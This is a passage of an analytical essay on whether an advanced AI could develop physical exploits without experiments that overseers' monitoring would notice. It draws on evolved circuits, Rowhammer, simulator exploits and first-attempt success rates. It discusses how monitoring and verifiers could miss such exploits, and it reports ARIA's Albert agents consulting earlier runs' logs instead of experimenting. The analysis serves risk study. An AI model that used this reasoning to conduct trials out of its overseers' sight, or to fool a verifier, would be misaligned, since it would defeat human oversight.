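They argue that new ideas are easy to come up with and that the hard part is judging which ones are worth years of work, so they do not blame a lack of creativity. Developers train language models to give answers that most people would find plausible, but a revolutionary theory looks wrong to most experts at first. Few scientists have written down how they decide which unpopular idea to pursue, so models have little to learn from.

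Recent results in mathematics show that AI systems can settle open questions once somebody has posed them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model combined techniques from two fields of mathematics to disprove a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial transformations can be reversed.

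Mullainathan calls the Erdős result a real conceptual advance because the model introduced small new abstractions instead of just searching through possibilities. These results make it hard to argue that AI systems can only repeat what they have read. They are less direct evidence against the claims of Zahavy or of Shalyt and colleagues, since mathematicians had already stated the conjectures and the axioms were fixed. A physicist proposing a new theory has to choose the premises and cannot prove by reasoning alone that nature obeys them.

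Work in theoretical physics has been divided in a similar way. In February 2026, physicists used an AI system to simplify a formula for the scattering of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. According to a research roundup by Anthropic (2026), people identified the problem, and the model simplified and generalised the answer.

For most exploits, though, an AI system would not need a discovery in Category C. Rowhammer is a new use of known physics, so it belongs in Category A, where AI systems have been most successful. An exploit only has to work, so its designer may not need a correct explanation of why it does.

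The history of relativity offers an example of two explanations that predict the same thing. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and compared their travel times. Physicists then believed that light moved through a substance called the ether. If the Earth travels through the ether at speed v, light at speed c should take 2L/c ÷ (1 − v²/c²) for a round trip along an arm of length L that points in the direction of travel, but only 2L/c ÷ √(1 − v²/c²) along the perpendicular arm. At the Earth's orbital speed, these times differ by about one part in 200 million. The instrument could have detected this difference, but the expected difference did not appear.

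Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and explained the Michelson–Morley result by proposing that objects moving through it become shorter in the direction of travel. If the interferometer arm pointing in that direction shrinks by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), light takes the same time to travel out and back along both arms. Einstein explained the same result without an ether. Both theories predict the same reading on the instrument.

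That no AI system has made a Category C discovery is therefore reassuring mainly about unknown fundamental laws, where the visibility argument was already strongest. It offers little reassurance about new materials and devices. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that much of chemistry and condensed matter physics may have no simple underlying theory to find, because effects at different scales cannot be separated. In those fields, a system that predicts accurately without an explanation may be the best anyone can build.

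### An enzyme system found in DNA databases

AI agents recently found something new in existing biological data. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and discovered an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to cut up the DNA of viruses, and scientists have adapted it to edit genes. The search would have taken a single agent more than two years of continuous work.

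The agents found a promising candidate without a new experiment, but the databases did not show what the new system does, and this was still unknown in early October. Anyone who wanted to use the system would need to know its function. A DNA sequence can show that an enzyme has familiar relatives, but biologists usually have to test the enzyme to learn what it acts on and under what conditions.

The discovery also led to a dispute over credit. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told *The New York Times*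 in September that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

If people guided the agents closely, the case is weaker evidence of what AI systems can infer unaided. The models trained on old texts present the same difficulty, because it is hard to prove that a system had no help. The dispute matters less for the visibility argument, because a search of existing records would have had almost no physical effect beyond the computing it used, whoever deserves the credit.

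### Discovery with experiments

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes two tests in which an AI system chooses its own experiments. The agency built a system called Albert, in which a language model plays several roles. Albert first tries out the available instruments, then repeatedly proposes hypotheses, chooses one to test, runs the experiment and studies the result. It stops when it believes it has a complete theory, and after 24 hours it has to submit its best one.

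In the Albert benchmark, the system explores five simulated worlds. Each has three to six instruments and about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, so remembering a textbook does not help. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that future models cannot learn them in training. It published these results in June 2026:

| World | Rules found by GPT-5.5 | Rules found by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
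| Chemistry | All 5 | 2 |
| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
| Ecology | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Genetics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Physics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |

If every world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found no more than 18 of the 25. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months, so these figures are not a limit on what models can do. They show that models can discover unfamiliar rules when they can experiment, which is evidence against the view that language models only recall what they have read.

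The scoring makes the models look more reliable than they would be on a first attempt. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best result. If a model had a 40 per cent chance of finding every rule in a single run, it would have a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.6³) of doing so at least once in three independent runs. ARIA also does not deduct points for wrong rules, although a designer who relied on a mixture of right and wrong rules could easily build something that failed.

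The simulated worlds are also simpler than ours. ARIA describes them as completely observable, whereas a real laboratory contains many influences that nobody measures. Their experiments need no materials or equipment, so the benchmark cannot show whether a macroscale model would register the equivalent physical experiments.

ARIA's second test, the Alloy benchmark, does penalize experiments. Albert has to mix 40 base compounds, which interact in unexpected ways, to make a material of the highest possible quality. ARIA ran each version of the system 50 times. The score rewards quality and subtracts the same penalty for each experiment. An excellent material found after many experiments can therefore score the same as a decent one found after few, so the scores don't show how success changes with the number of experiments.

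In a simpler problem, good design cuts the maximum number of experiments from 779 to 12. Suppose exactly one pair among 40 compounds reacts, and that it reacts in any mixture containing both. There are 780 possible pairs, so testing them one at a time may take 779 experiments. The faster method is to put the compounds in a fixed order and find the shortest run from the start of the list that reacts. This takes at most six experiments if each one halves the range of possible lengths, and the last compound in that run must be one of the pair. Mixing that compound with half of the remaining candidates each time then identifies its partner in at most six more.

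Better reasoning has reduced the number of experiments from 779 to 12. It cannot reduce it to nine, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations and there are 780 pairs to distinguish. Getting by with nine or fewer would require prior knowledge about which compounds are likely to react, or experiments that yield more than a yes or a no. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be partly right, since intelligence can remove nearly all the trials that a clumsy search would need, while the few that remain can still be unavoidable. The visibility argument depends on whether a macroscale model would register a dozen small experiments.

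ARIA also tried giving Albert extra help with the Alloy problem. In some versions Albert could write its own programs, and in others it could pass general advice about strategy, but no specific answers, from one run to the next. Neither automatically helped much. Some of the programs were useful, but Albert spent long sessions debugging others.

Albert found that in early runs, agents that could see old logs or shared folders sometimes looked up previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules by experiment. ARIA had not intended to provide this help, and then isolated the runs from one another. An agent that read the logs could do fewer experiments because earlier agents had already done them, so counting only its own experiments would have underestimated how much it knew.

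## Experiments in which automated search exploited physics its designers had not modelled

ARIA's staff wrote every rule in Albert's simulated worlds, so Albert could not discover an effect they had left out, but a search on real hardware can find effects its designers did not model. In a few experiments, a computer tested many circuits on physical components and kept the ones that scored best. Some of these circuits worked in ways nobody had modelled.

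### A chip that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran such a search on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by loading a new string of bits. The chip is a grid of cells that each perform a simple logical operation and pass signals to their neighbours. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes using a ten-by-ten corner of the grid to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The corner had no clock or timing components. Its cells respond in under 5 nanoseconds, while even the faster tone takes 20,000 times as long to complete a cycle. Many people thought the task was impossible.

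Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm that started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a circuit. It loaded each circuit onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. It then copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. To produce the other 49, it chose parent strings, favouring those with high scores, usually spliced two together, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

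The algorithm ran for 5,000 generations, or 250,000 physical trials of five seconds each. The trials took about two weeks, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. None of the first 50 circuits showed any ability to do the task. By generation 3,500 the best circuit gave the right output apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100.

The search tested almost none of the roughly 10⁵⁴² possible strings. It succeeded because circuits that partly worked got some credit. In earlier experiments, Thompson had considered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, and those searches failed. This kind of search would also struggle to find an exploit that showed no sign of progress until it worked.

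Thompson then had a program hold cells at constant values, one after another, and keep each change that did not lower the score. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and some of those had no wired path to the output. The circuit worked much worse when the program held one particular cell constant, even though that cell's own output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells acted through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, physical channels that do not appear in the chip's logic diagram.

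The circuit tolerated temperature changes better than some later accounts suggest. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that it worked only at the laboratory's particular temperature. But Thompson found that it worked perfectly across the ten-degree range to which it had been exposed during the search, centred on about 31°C. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time.

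Moving the best circuit to a different region of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 per cent, and it also did worse on a second, nominally identical chip. In the new region, another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect, and 100 further generations restored perfect performance. Those generations took 5,000 trials, or 2 per cent of the original number, so an attacker that practised on its own hardware might need comparatively few trials on the target.

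The experiment supports the premise that gaining the knowledge takes physical trials, because the search needed a great many. It also counts against the premise that a macroscale model would register those trials. The equipment was a desktop computer and a plug-in card that held the chip, the tone generator and the measuring electronics. Thompson reports that the search took no human time, because he worked on another project while it ran. If the computer drew 100 watts, it would have used about 50 kilowatt-hours over the three weeks. That draw is a fiftieth of the daily variation in power use in the laboratory imagined earlier. A model that tracked individual purchases might have included the chip, which was a test version not yet on sale.

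### A circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar search. Layzell wanted a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal. The search could connect ten transistors in any way through a board of electronic switches, but could not use the capacitors that engineers normally rely on for timing.

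Preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation failed, because random connections almost never oscillate. Layzell therefore also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Ten of the 20 runs then produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the circuits amplified radio waves from nearby computers. These signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds of each measurement.

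Other circuits depended on other equipment in the laboratory. In earlier experiments, some used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as a path to ground, and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 per cent.

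Bird and Layzell do not report how many circuits the search tried, but each trial was very short. The computer set the switches in less than a millisecond, waited five milliseconds for the circuit to settle, and measured it for two milliseconds. At eight milliseconds each, a million trials would take a little over two hours, plus the computer's own processing time. A search can therefore run many trials without a large footprint. The apparatus again fitted on a bench and ran on ordinary power.

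Some physical searches are harder to leave unattended. Bird, Layzell and colleagues note in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003) that testing physical robots usually requires constant supervision, which is one reason researchers test them in simulation. Overseers would be more likely to notice a search that needed moving machinery and people to look after it.

In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew a device that could distinguish sounds, without using a computer. He put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where electric current made threads of iron grow between them. He didn't specify what structure the threads should form, but supplied more current when the device behaved as he wanted. In about half a day it could distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one. He also grew versions that responded to magnetism and to acidity.

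### Whether the designers knew the physics

None of these devices used an unknown law of nature. Engineers had understood radio reception for about a century, and Layzell had even designed his scoring rule to give no credit for frequencies of 60 hertz or below, so that the 50-hertz hum of the British mains would not count as oscillation. He had not allowed for stray signals from the computers beside the experiment.

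The oscilloscope was equally easy to model once somebody knew it mattered. When the researchers added it to a simulation as an electrical resistance, the simulated circuit worked. In both cases, the designers had left out an effect of known laws.

Thompson's chip is a harder case. He deliberately let the search use the chip's full physical behaviour, and he explains that designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. Later analysis showed that the unconnected cells lie beside signal paths whose exact timing is critical, but it did not identify the effect that lets the circuit distinguish long pulses from short ones. Bird and Layzell mention stray capacitance as a possibility. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

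The search exploited this unmeasured behaviour of a complex device without anyone understanding it. Overseers might likewise fail to find an exploit by reading an AI system's explanation of its plan, because the system might have no explanation for the exploit either.

The radio also shows why simulated trials cannot always replace physical ones. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the result to the search taking place in a physical medium. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can contain only the interactions its programmer specifies. They built a simulation with all the stray capacitance they expected in a physical oscillator, but the simulated circuits failed to oscillate. This supports the need for physical trials when a search has no other source of information. It does not apply to a designer that already knows how radios work, since an engineer could have drawn a receiver circuit.

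### Disturbance errors in memory chips

Human researchers found the errors behind Rowhammer by reasoning and then testing. Mutlu (2023) recalls in *Retrospective* that his research group was studying how memory chips fail as manufacturers make them smaller. The group knew that disturbance errors were significant in flash memory and wanted to know how common they were in DRAM, the main memory of most computers. In the summer of 2012, it began looking for them with test equipment it had built for other memory research.

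In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) report errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. They tested the modules in a heated chamber, on eight programmable circuit boards connected to two computers. They also produced errors on ordinary Intel and AMD computers, using software that needed no special privileges. They suggested possible physical causes but could not say definitively which was responsible.

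The discovery required physical trials, but these would have been hard to spot from outside. A room with a few circuit boards and two computers looks like any other electronics laboratory, and this one was used for ordinary memory research. Trials on a standard computer needed no new equipment.

Manufacturers had known about disturbance errors in general since the first commercial DRAM chip and screened their products for them. Intel had filed patents on this particular problem by 2012. Faulty chips still reached customers, and in 2015 security researchers at Google demonstrated the first working attacks.

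Remedying this known effect by adding it to the model has been difficult. Manufacturers said their next generation of chips, DDR4, was free of the problem, but researchers refuted this in 2020. Mutlu wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet found an efficient and completely secure solution. That year his group described a second kind of disturbance, called RowPress, in chips that researchers had been studying closely for a decade.

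The problem has continued in newer hardware. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google showed that all 15 SK Hynix DDR5 modules they tested were vulnerable, and a team at the University of Toronto produced errors in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card. The DDR5 standard now includes a stronger defence, but many computers in use in 2026 have memory without it. A world model built on the manufacturers' assurances would have been wrong at several points, even if its developers knew about the effect.

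### Exploits that work only in a simulator

Most evolutionary searches run in simulators, because simulated physics often runs much faster than real time and a computer can test many more designs. These searches also find unexpected solutions, but often by exploiting mistakes in the simulator. Lehman and colleagues collected examples from the researchers involved:

| Simulated task | Flaw in the simulator | Solution the search found |
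|---|---|---|
| Swimming | Small errors accumulated in fast movements | Twitch small body parts to gain free energy |
| Moving across the ground | Creatures with few cells got coarser time steps | Sink into the ground between steps and let the simulator push the body out |
| Stopping an aircraft on a carrier | Very large forces overflowed and counted as zero | Brake with enormous force |
| Arranging carbon atoms with low energy | Nothing stopped atoms from sharing one location | Put every atom at the same point |

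The physicists in the carbon project corrected their model, but the search then found another arrangement that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

None of these solutions would work in reality. Trials in a faulty simulator reveal facts about the simulator, so an AI system could not rely on them to achieve a particular physical effect. This supports the visibility argument, because the system would still need physical data to tell a real effect from a simulator error.

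The aircraft example also shows a danger that the visibility argument does not cover. The simulator gave the braking system a perfect score for low stress on the aircraft and pilot, although the real forces would have been enormous. A verifier that relied on the same calculation would have approved the system, and the first physical trial would have caused an accident. The search was only optimising for a high score, and it found the flaw without any harmful aim or hidden experiments. It did so almost immediately, although the researcher had expected the problem to take many generations.

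A planner that optimises against a world model can therefore cause harm through physics the model omits or misdescribes, even if the planner has no information about the real effect. Such an accident only requires the model to wrongly rate a plan as acceptable, whereas a deliberate exploit requires the plan to work in the world as intended.

### How many trials a better search would need

A more intelligent system could need fewer trials than Thompson's 250,000. His algorithm received one number from each trial and kept no record of why a circuit had failed. A system that reasoned about causes could choose more informative trials.

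A search might, for example, measure the cells before designing anything. A ten-by-ten grid has 100 cells and 180 pairs of immediate neighbours, so one five-second measurement of each would take 280 trials and about 23 minutes, compared with the 250,000 trials the evolutionary search used. This might not be enough, because the circuit contains many feedback loops and its behaviour may depend on larger groups of cells. Even careful analysis of a single working circuit can fail to identify the central effect, as the later failure to explain this circuit's timing shows. But a model that records only a laboratory's total power use would not detect either set of trials.

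Simulation can also reduce the number of physical trials if it is accurate enough. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that first learned a wide range of gaits in a simulator. When the researchers damaged one of its legs, the robot took less than two minutes and a short series of physical trials to find a gait that still worked. The simulator did not have to represent the damage exactly, because the robot could test gaits physically.

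AI systems are taking over parts of automated circuit design, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of Thompson's or Layzell's experiment using one. In *VPR-Evolve* (July 2026), a team of language-model agents plans, writes and reviews changes to the algorithms in software that arranges circuits on an FPGA. The project concerns the layout of conventional circuits, not unusual physical behaviour of the chip.

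*Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (August 2026) comes closer to replacing the evolutionary search. It trains a neural network on many circuits with random wiring, and the network can then configure a new circuit without testing a population of candidates. The network works on circuits about 1.7 times as large as those it was trained on. But its circuits consist of idealised logic gates, so it cannot exploit the kind of coupling between cells that Thompson's algorithm used.

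A network trained on measurements from thousands of real chips might learn such couplings and then successfully configure an unfamiliar chip on the first attempt. The physical trials would still have happened, but earlier and on other chips, much as AlphaFold relied on decades of laboratory work on other proteins.

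## How often new designs work the first time

Engineers already design most new devices from measurements that other people made on earlier ones. In several fields, people have counted how often these designs work on the first attempt. The counts show which gaps in knowledge make first attempts fail, and how much testing came before the successes. They describe people with ordinary budgets, so we can't infer from them what a superintelligence could do.

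### Chips

Chip designers work with components that factories have measured thoroughly, and they simulate a design for months before manufacture, yet few designs are right the first time. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, surveys the industry every two years with the Wilson Research Group. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 per cent of respondents who worked on custom chips reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version needed no revision before production.

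Earlier rates were higher. Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* puts them between 30 and 33 per cent from 2010 to 2020, apart from 26 per cent in 2018, and Siemens' *Part 12* (2022) gives 24 per cent for 2022. But the organisers changed how they recruited respondents in 2024, so Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises caution in comparing exact figures from before and after. This doesn't affect the comparison behind the fall from 14.4 to 5 per cent, though the sample is small. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 320 respondents who worked on custom chips, so 5 per cent is about 16 people. It also had especially strong participation from projects on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complex chips.

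Errors in logic and function remain a major cause of revisions. Respondents also blamed firmware, security, power, clocking and timing, and Siemens EDA warns against attributing the decline to any single cause. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, an executive at the design-software company Synopsys says that 70 per cent of revisions in the 2024 survey came from design errors due to changes in the specification. He takes this to mean that somebody misunderstood what the chip was supposed to do. This supports the first-attempt argument, because such mistakes don't come from unknown physics and a more careful designer could avoid many of them without any experiment.

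Other failures are closer to unmodeled physics. In the 2022 survey, nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million logic gates needed a revision because of their analog circuits, which use continuously varying voltages instead of zeros and ones. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* also describes chips in which every block is correct and every formal proof succeeds, but the proofs cover only the properties that were specified, and the finished product fails because of how its parts interact under real operating conditions.

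First-silicon success is a demanding standard, because a chip that needs a revision may still do most of what its designers intended. An exploit has to produce only one effect. The low rate is also partly a choice, since a company that can afford a second version has less reason to spend another six months perfecting the first. Semiconductor Engineering reports that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four revisions, and that companies that build chips for their own use budget for them.

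### Rockets

Rockets also use familiar physics, but no test on the ground can reproduce a whole flight. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* gives the record of new orbital rockets from 2010 to March 2025:

| Flight | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 40 | 45 per cent |
| Second | 7 of 26 | 27 per cent |
| Third | 1 of 18 | 6 per cent |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 | 15 per cent |
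| Fifth | 0 of 12 | 0 per cent |

Maiden flights therefore succeeded 55 per cent of the time. The later rows probably exaggerate how quickly developers learn, because they leave out rockets such as Terran 1 and RS-1, which each failed on their first flight and never flew again.

The success rate of maiden flights shows little sign of long-term improvement. In 2013 the launch-data company Seradata counted 11 failures in 22 maiden flights since 1990. Only three of the ten since 2000 had failed, and Seradata took this as a sign that new rockets were becoming more reliable, but later figures do not support that conclusion.

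Experienced developers' new rockets fail much less often than newcomers' rockets, and first flights tend to go better the more a rocket inherits from earlier ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) reports that, between 1980 and 2002, operators who had never launched a rocket successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18 attempts with new rockets. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018), which also counts modified versions of existing rockets, reports a lower failure rate for experienced developers, with 15 failures in 151 first and second launches, or about 10 per cent.

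Cross and Vesely, who both worked for NASA, also compared the record with the usual risk calculation, which combines failure probabilities for the separate parts. Such calculations predict far fewer early failures than occur. They describe a mature rocket, whose worst design errors have already shown up in flight, and they miss errors that only a test of the complete system would reveal. For a hypothetical new rocket from an experienced developer, Cross and Vesely estimate a 13 per cent chance of failure on the first flight and 1.3 per cent after ten successful ones. Using the mature figure for the first flight would therefore understate the risk tenfold. The verifier of an AI system could make the same mistake if its model included only failures that were already known.

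Nine of the 15 failures in their data involved upper-stage engines, the separation of stages, or the separation of the fairing, the shell that protects the payload. These engines and separation systems normally operate high above the ground, in conditions that are hard to reproduce fully before flight, so the failures also suggest which tests were missing.

As with chips, some launch failures reflect a choice. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft from August 2025, says that developers who follow a "fail fast" approach have more early failures than those who try to remove every weakness before launch. When Isar Aerospace's Spectrum fell into the sea after about half a minute in March 2025, the company's chief executive called the flight "a great success". The rocket carried instruments instead of a customer's satellite, and the company got measurements from the flight. NASA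 took the opposite approach with the Space Launch System, spending more than $20 billion and over ten years on the rocket before its successful first flight in 2022.

The James Webb Space Telescope is a better guide to what people can do when they get only one attempt. It was too large to launch unfolded and travelled too far away for astronauts to repair. NASA counted 344 points at which a single failure could have ended or badly damaged the mission. If those points were independent, each would have to work 99.8 per cent of the time to give the telescope a 50 per cent chance of passing them all. The telescope unfolded without a serious fault in January 2022.

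That was a first attempt only in a limited sense, because engineers had unfolded the sunshield and mirrors on the ground many times. They found tears in the sunshield, and in 2018 some of its fasteners came loose during a test that simulated the noise of a launch. Without those tests, the telescope might well have failed. People can therefore make a very complicated device work the first time, but this one took about $10 billion and years of partial tests. Any macroscale model that covered large engineering projects would have registered that spending and testing.

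### Robots trained in simulation

A robot can perform a task on real hardware after practising only in simulation. In *VIRAL*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a control program in simulation, on as many as 64 graphics processors, then ran it without further training on a real Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. Using an ordinary colour camera, the robot walked, put objects down and picked up others for up to 54 cycles in a row.

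The training varied the lighting, materials, camera settings and sensor delays so that the program learned to cope with many possible worlds. If the real world resembles one of them closely enough, the program works without having to identify which one. This is a practical version of designing for every plausible guess, one of the methods Yudkowsky and Soares list.

But the result depended on measurements of the robot. He, Wang and colleagues had to match the simulated hands and cameras to the real ones, and they could vary the lighting in training only because they knew that lighting mattered. Researchers who work this way can also try a program on the robot, improve the simulator and train again, so a program that needs no training on real hardware may not be the first one its developers tried.

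This is still strong evidence that simulation can replace a great deal of physical practice, especially for tasks like walking and grasping, where the robot can observe what happens and correct itself. The evidence is weaker for a device that has to work without feedback, and it provides little information about effects missing from every version of the simulator.

### Proteins, antibodies and viruses designed by AI

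In biology, the success rate of AI-designed molecules has risen quickly. A common task is to design a protein that binds to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cell. In 2022 researchers in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington tested tens of thousands of designs for each target, and generally fewer than 1 per cent bound. A year later the same laboratory reached about 19 per cent with RFdiffusion, a system that generates protein structures. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa et al., 2025) reports success rates between 10 and 100 per cent, depending on the target, averaging about 46 per cent.

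"One-shot" here means that researchers need only one small round of designs for each target, not that a single design is enough. The teams chose different targets and binding thresholds, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but the improvement is far too large to be explained by these differences.

Antibodies are harder to design because they bind through flexible loops whose shape is difficult to predict. Before 2025, typically fewer than one in a thousand computer-designed antibodies bound their target. In June 2025, Chai Discovery tested its Chai-2 system on 52 targets, with at most 20 designs for each, and about 16 per cent of the designs bound. That November, Nabla Bio reported that its JAM-2 system had produced binders for all 16 of its test targets. On average, about 18 per cent of its full antibodies and about 39 per cent of a simpler kind bound.

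Whole genomes are even harder to get right, because many genes have to work together. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes AI-designed genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The team tested about 300 designs, and 16 of them, about 5 per cent, produced working viruses. The designs followed the general plan of a small natural virus that biologists have studied for decades. Nobody had previously produced a working genome this way, so there is no earlier rate for comparison.

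Success in these tests also means only that a protein binds its target. Such a protein may still be useless as a medicine if it is unstable or provokes an immune reaction. A drug developer who needs a protein that binds, stays stable and avoids an immune reaction will have a much lower success rate than the binding figures suggest.

A single design with a 10 per cent chance of working will probably fail, but among fifty independent designs with the same chance, at least one will almost certainly work. The chance that all fifty fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. At the 5 per cent rate of the bacteriophage genomes, fifty independent attempts would give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success.

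The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that designs succeed or fail independently, and the Chai-2 results show how wrong that can be. If every design had an independent 16 per cent chance of binding, 20 designs would yield at least one binder for about 97 per cent of targets. Chai-2 found one for only about half of its targets. Some targets were evidently easy for the system, while every design failed against others. An average success rate therefore overstates the chance of success for someone who needs a binder for one particular target and cannot choose an easier one.

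Making fifty designs is also an experiment that others might notice. Somebody has to produce all fifty and then find out which ones work, unless they intend to use every one. How noticeable this is varies widely. Fifty attempts to launch a rocket would be among the largest projects in the world. Fifty antibodies fit on three small laboratory plates, and Chai Discovery's process took about two weeks from design to laboratory result. Fifty attempts to disturb a memory chip could be over in seconds.

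The rising success rates therefore affect the visibility argument mainly by making the experiments smaller. A researcher who once had to screen tens of thousands of proteins may now need to test only twenty. A macroscale model would be more likely to register the larger screen, although even that fits in one well-equipped laboratory. As with AlphaFold, the improvement depends on a large archive of existing protein data.

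### Materials predicted by calculation

Physicists have predicted a few remarkable materials before anyone made them. In 2017 two groups calculated that lanthanum hydride, a compound with ten hydrogen atoms for each lanthanum atom, would conduct electricity without resistance at up to roughly 280 kelvin (7°C) under enormous pressure. By 2019 experimenters had made it and measured superconductivity at 250 to 260 kelvin under nearly two million times atmospheric pressure. No earlier superconductor had worked at such a high temperature.

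The calculations were right about the compound and only about 10 per cent too high on the temperature, but they left out the quantum motion of the atomic nuclei. Calculations that treated the nuclei as classical particles implied that the crystal should distort at the pressures used in some of the experiments. In 2020 Errea and colleagues showed that quantum motion keeps the crystal stable, so the material worked better than the simpler theory predicted.

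A calculation can show that a material would have a property without showing how to make the material, as happened with yttrium hydride. The same kind of calculation indicated that a version with ten hydrogen atoms per yttrium atom would superconduct above 300 kelvin, which is warmer than most rooms. Experimenters who tried to make it instead obtained compounds with six or nine hydrogen atoms per yttrium atom, which superconducted only below about 220 and 240 kelvin respectively.

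The share of hydride predictions that fail is hard to estimate because researchers often don't publish unsuccessful attempts. A broader figure comes from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that tried to make inorganic compounds which calculations had predicted would be stable. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) originally reported that it had made 41 of 58 compounds in 17 days, a failure rate of 29 per cent. Only 37 per cent of the 355 individual recipes it tested produced the intended compound.

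Even the 41 successes are disputed. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argue that many of its products were known compounds in which some atoms sit in random positions, a kind of disorder the calculations had ignored. If they are right, an omission in the model led people to misread the experiment as well as the prediction.

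Trials like these leave very different traces from a rocket programme. The experimenters squeezed the lanthanum hydride samples, which were far smaller than a grain of sand, between the tips of two diamonds. This took very little energy, but the equipment was highly specialised, and the teams analysed the crystals with X-rays from large accelerator facilities. A macroscale model that tracked only energy and materials would miss the samples, but one that tracked specialised equipment might register the experiments.

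### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of people predicting an effect in a new physical regime. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives an example of a bad forecast. Admiral William Leahy, a senior adviser to the US president, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen points out that Leahy was technically knowledgeable and that the bomb was implausible to anyone who didn't know a good deal of recent physics. Leahy's experience was with chemical explosives, so it didn't help him predict whether a nuclear one would work.

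The discovery of fission is evidence partly against both sides of the dispute. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and concluded that they had probably made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the same year that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces. She was right that this could happen, but hardly anyone took the idea seriously until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified one of the fragments in December 1938. A better reasoner might have taken fission seriously four years earlier from published data, which fits the first-attempt argument. But chemists still needed further experiments to confirm Noddack's hypothesis.

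On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the complete weapon. Its designers were confident that it would work, and experiments had given them good reason to be. Physicists had spent years measuring how neutrons interact with uranium. In December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, which confirmed that the basic process worked. In early 1945 Otto Frisch's group at the Los Alamos laboratory produced, for a small fraction of a second, the much faster chain reaction on which a bomb depends. Engineers had also tested the weapon's non-nuclear parts separately.

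The decision not to test was also partly due to a shortage of enriched uranium, since a full test would have used most of the available supply. The first use succeeded without a full test, but only after many smaller tests had covered every step except putting all the parts together.

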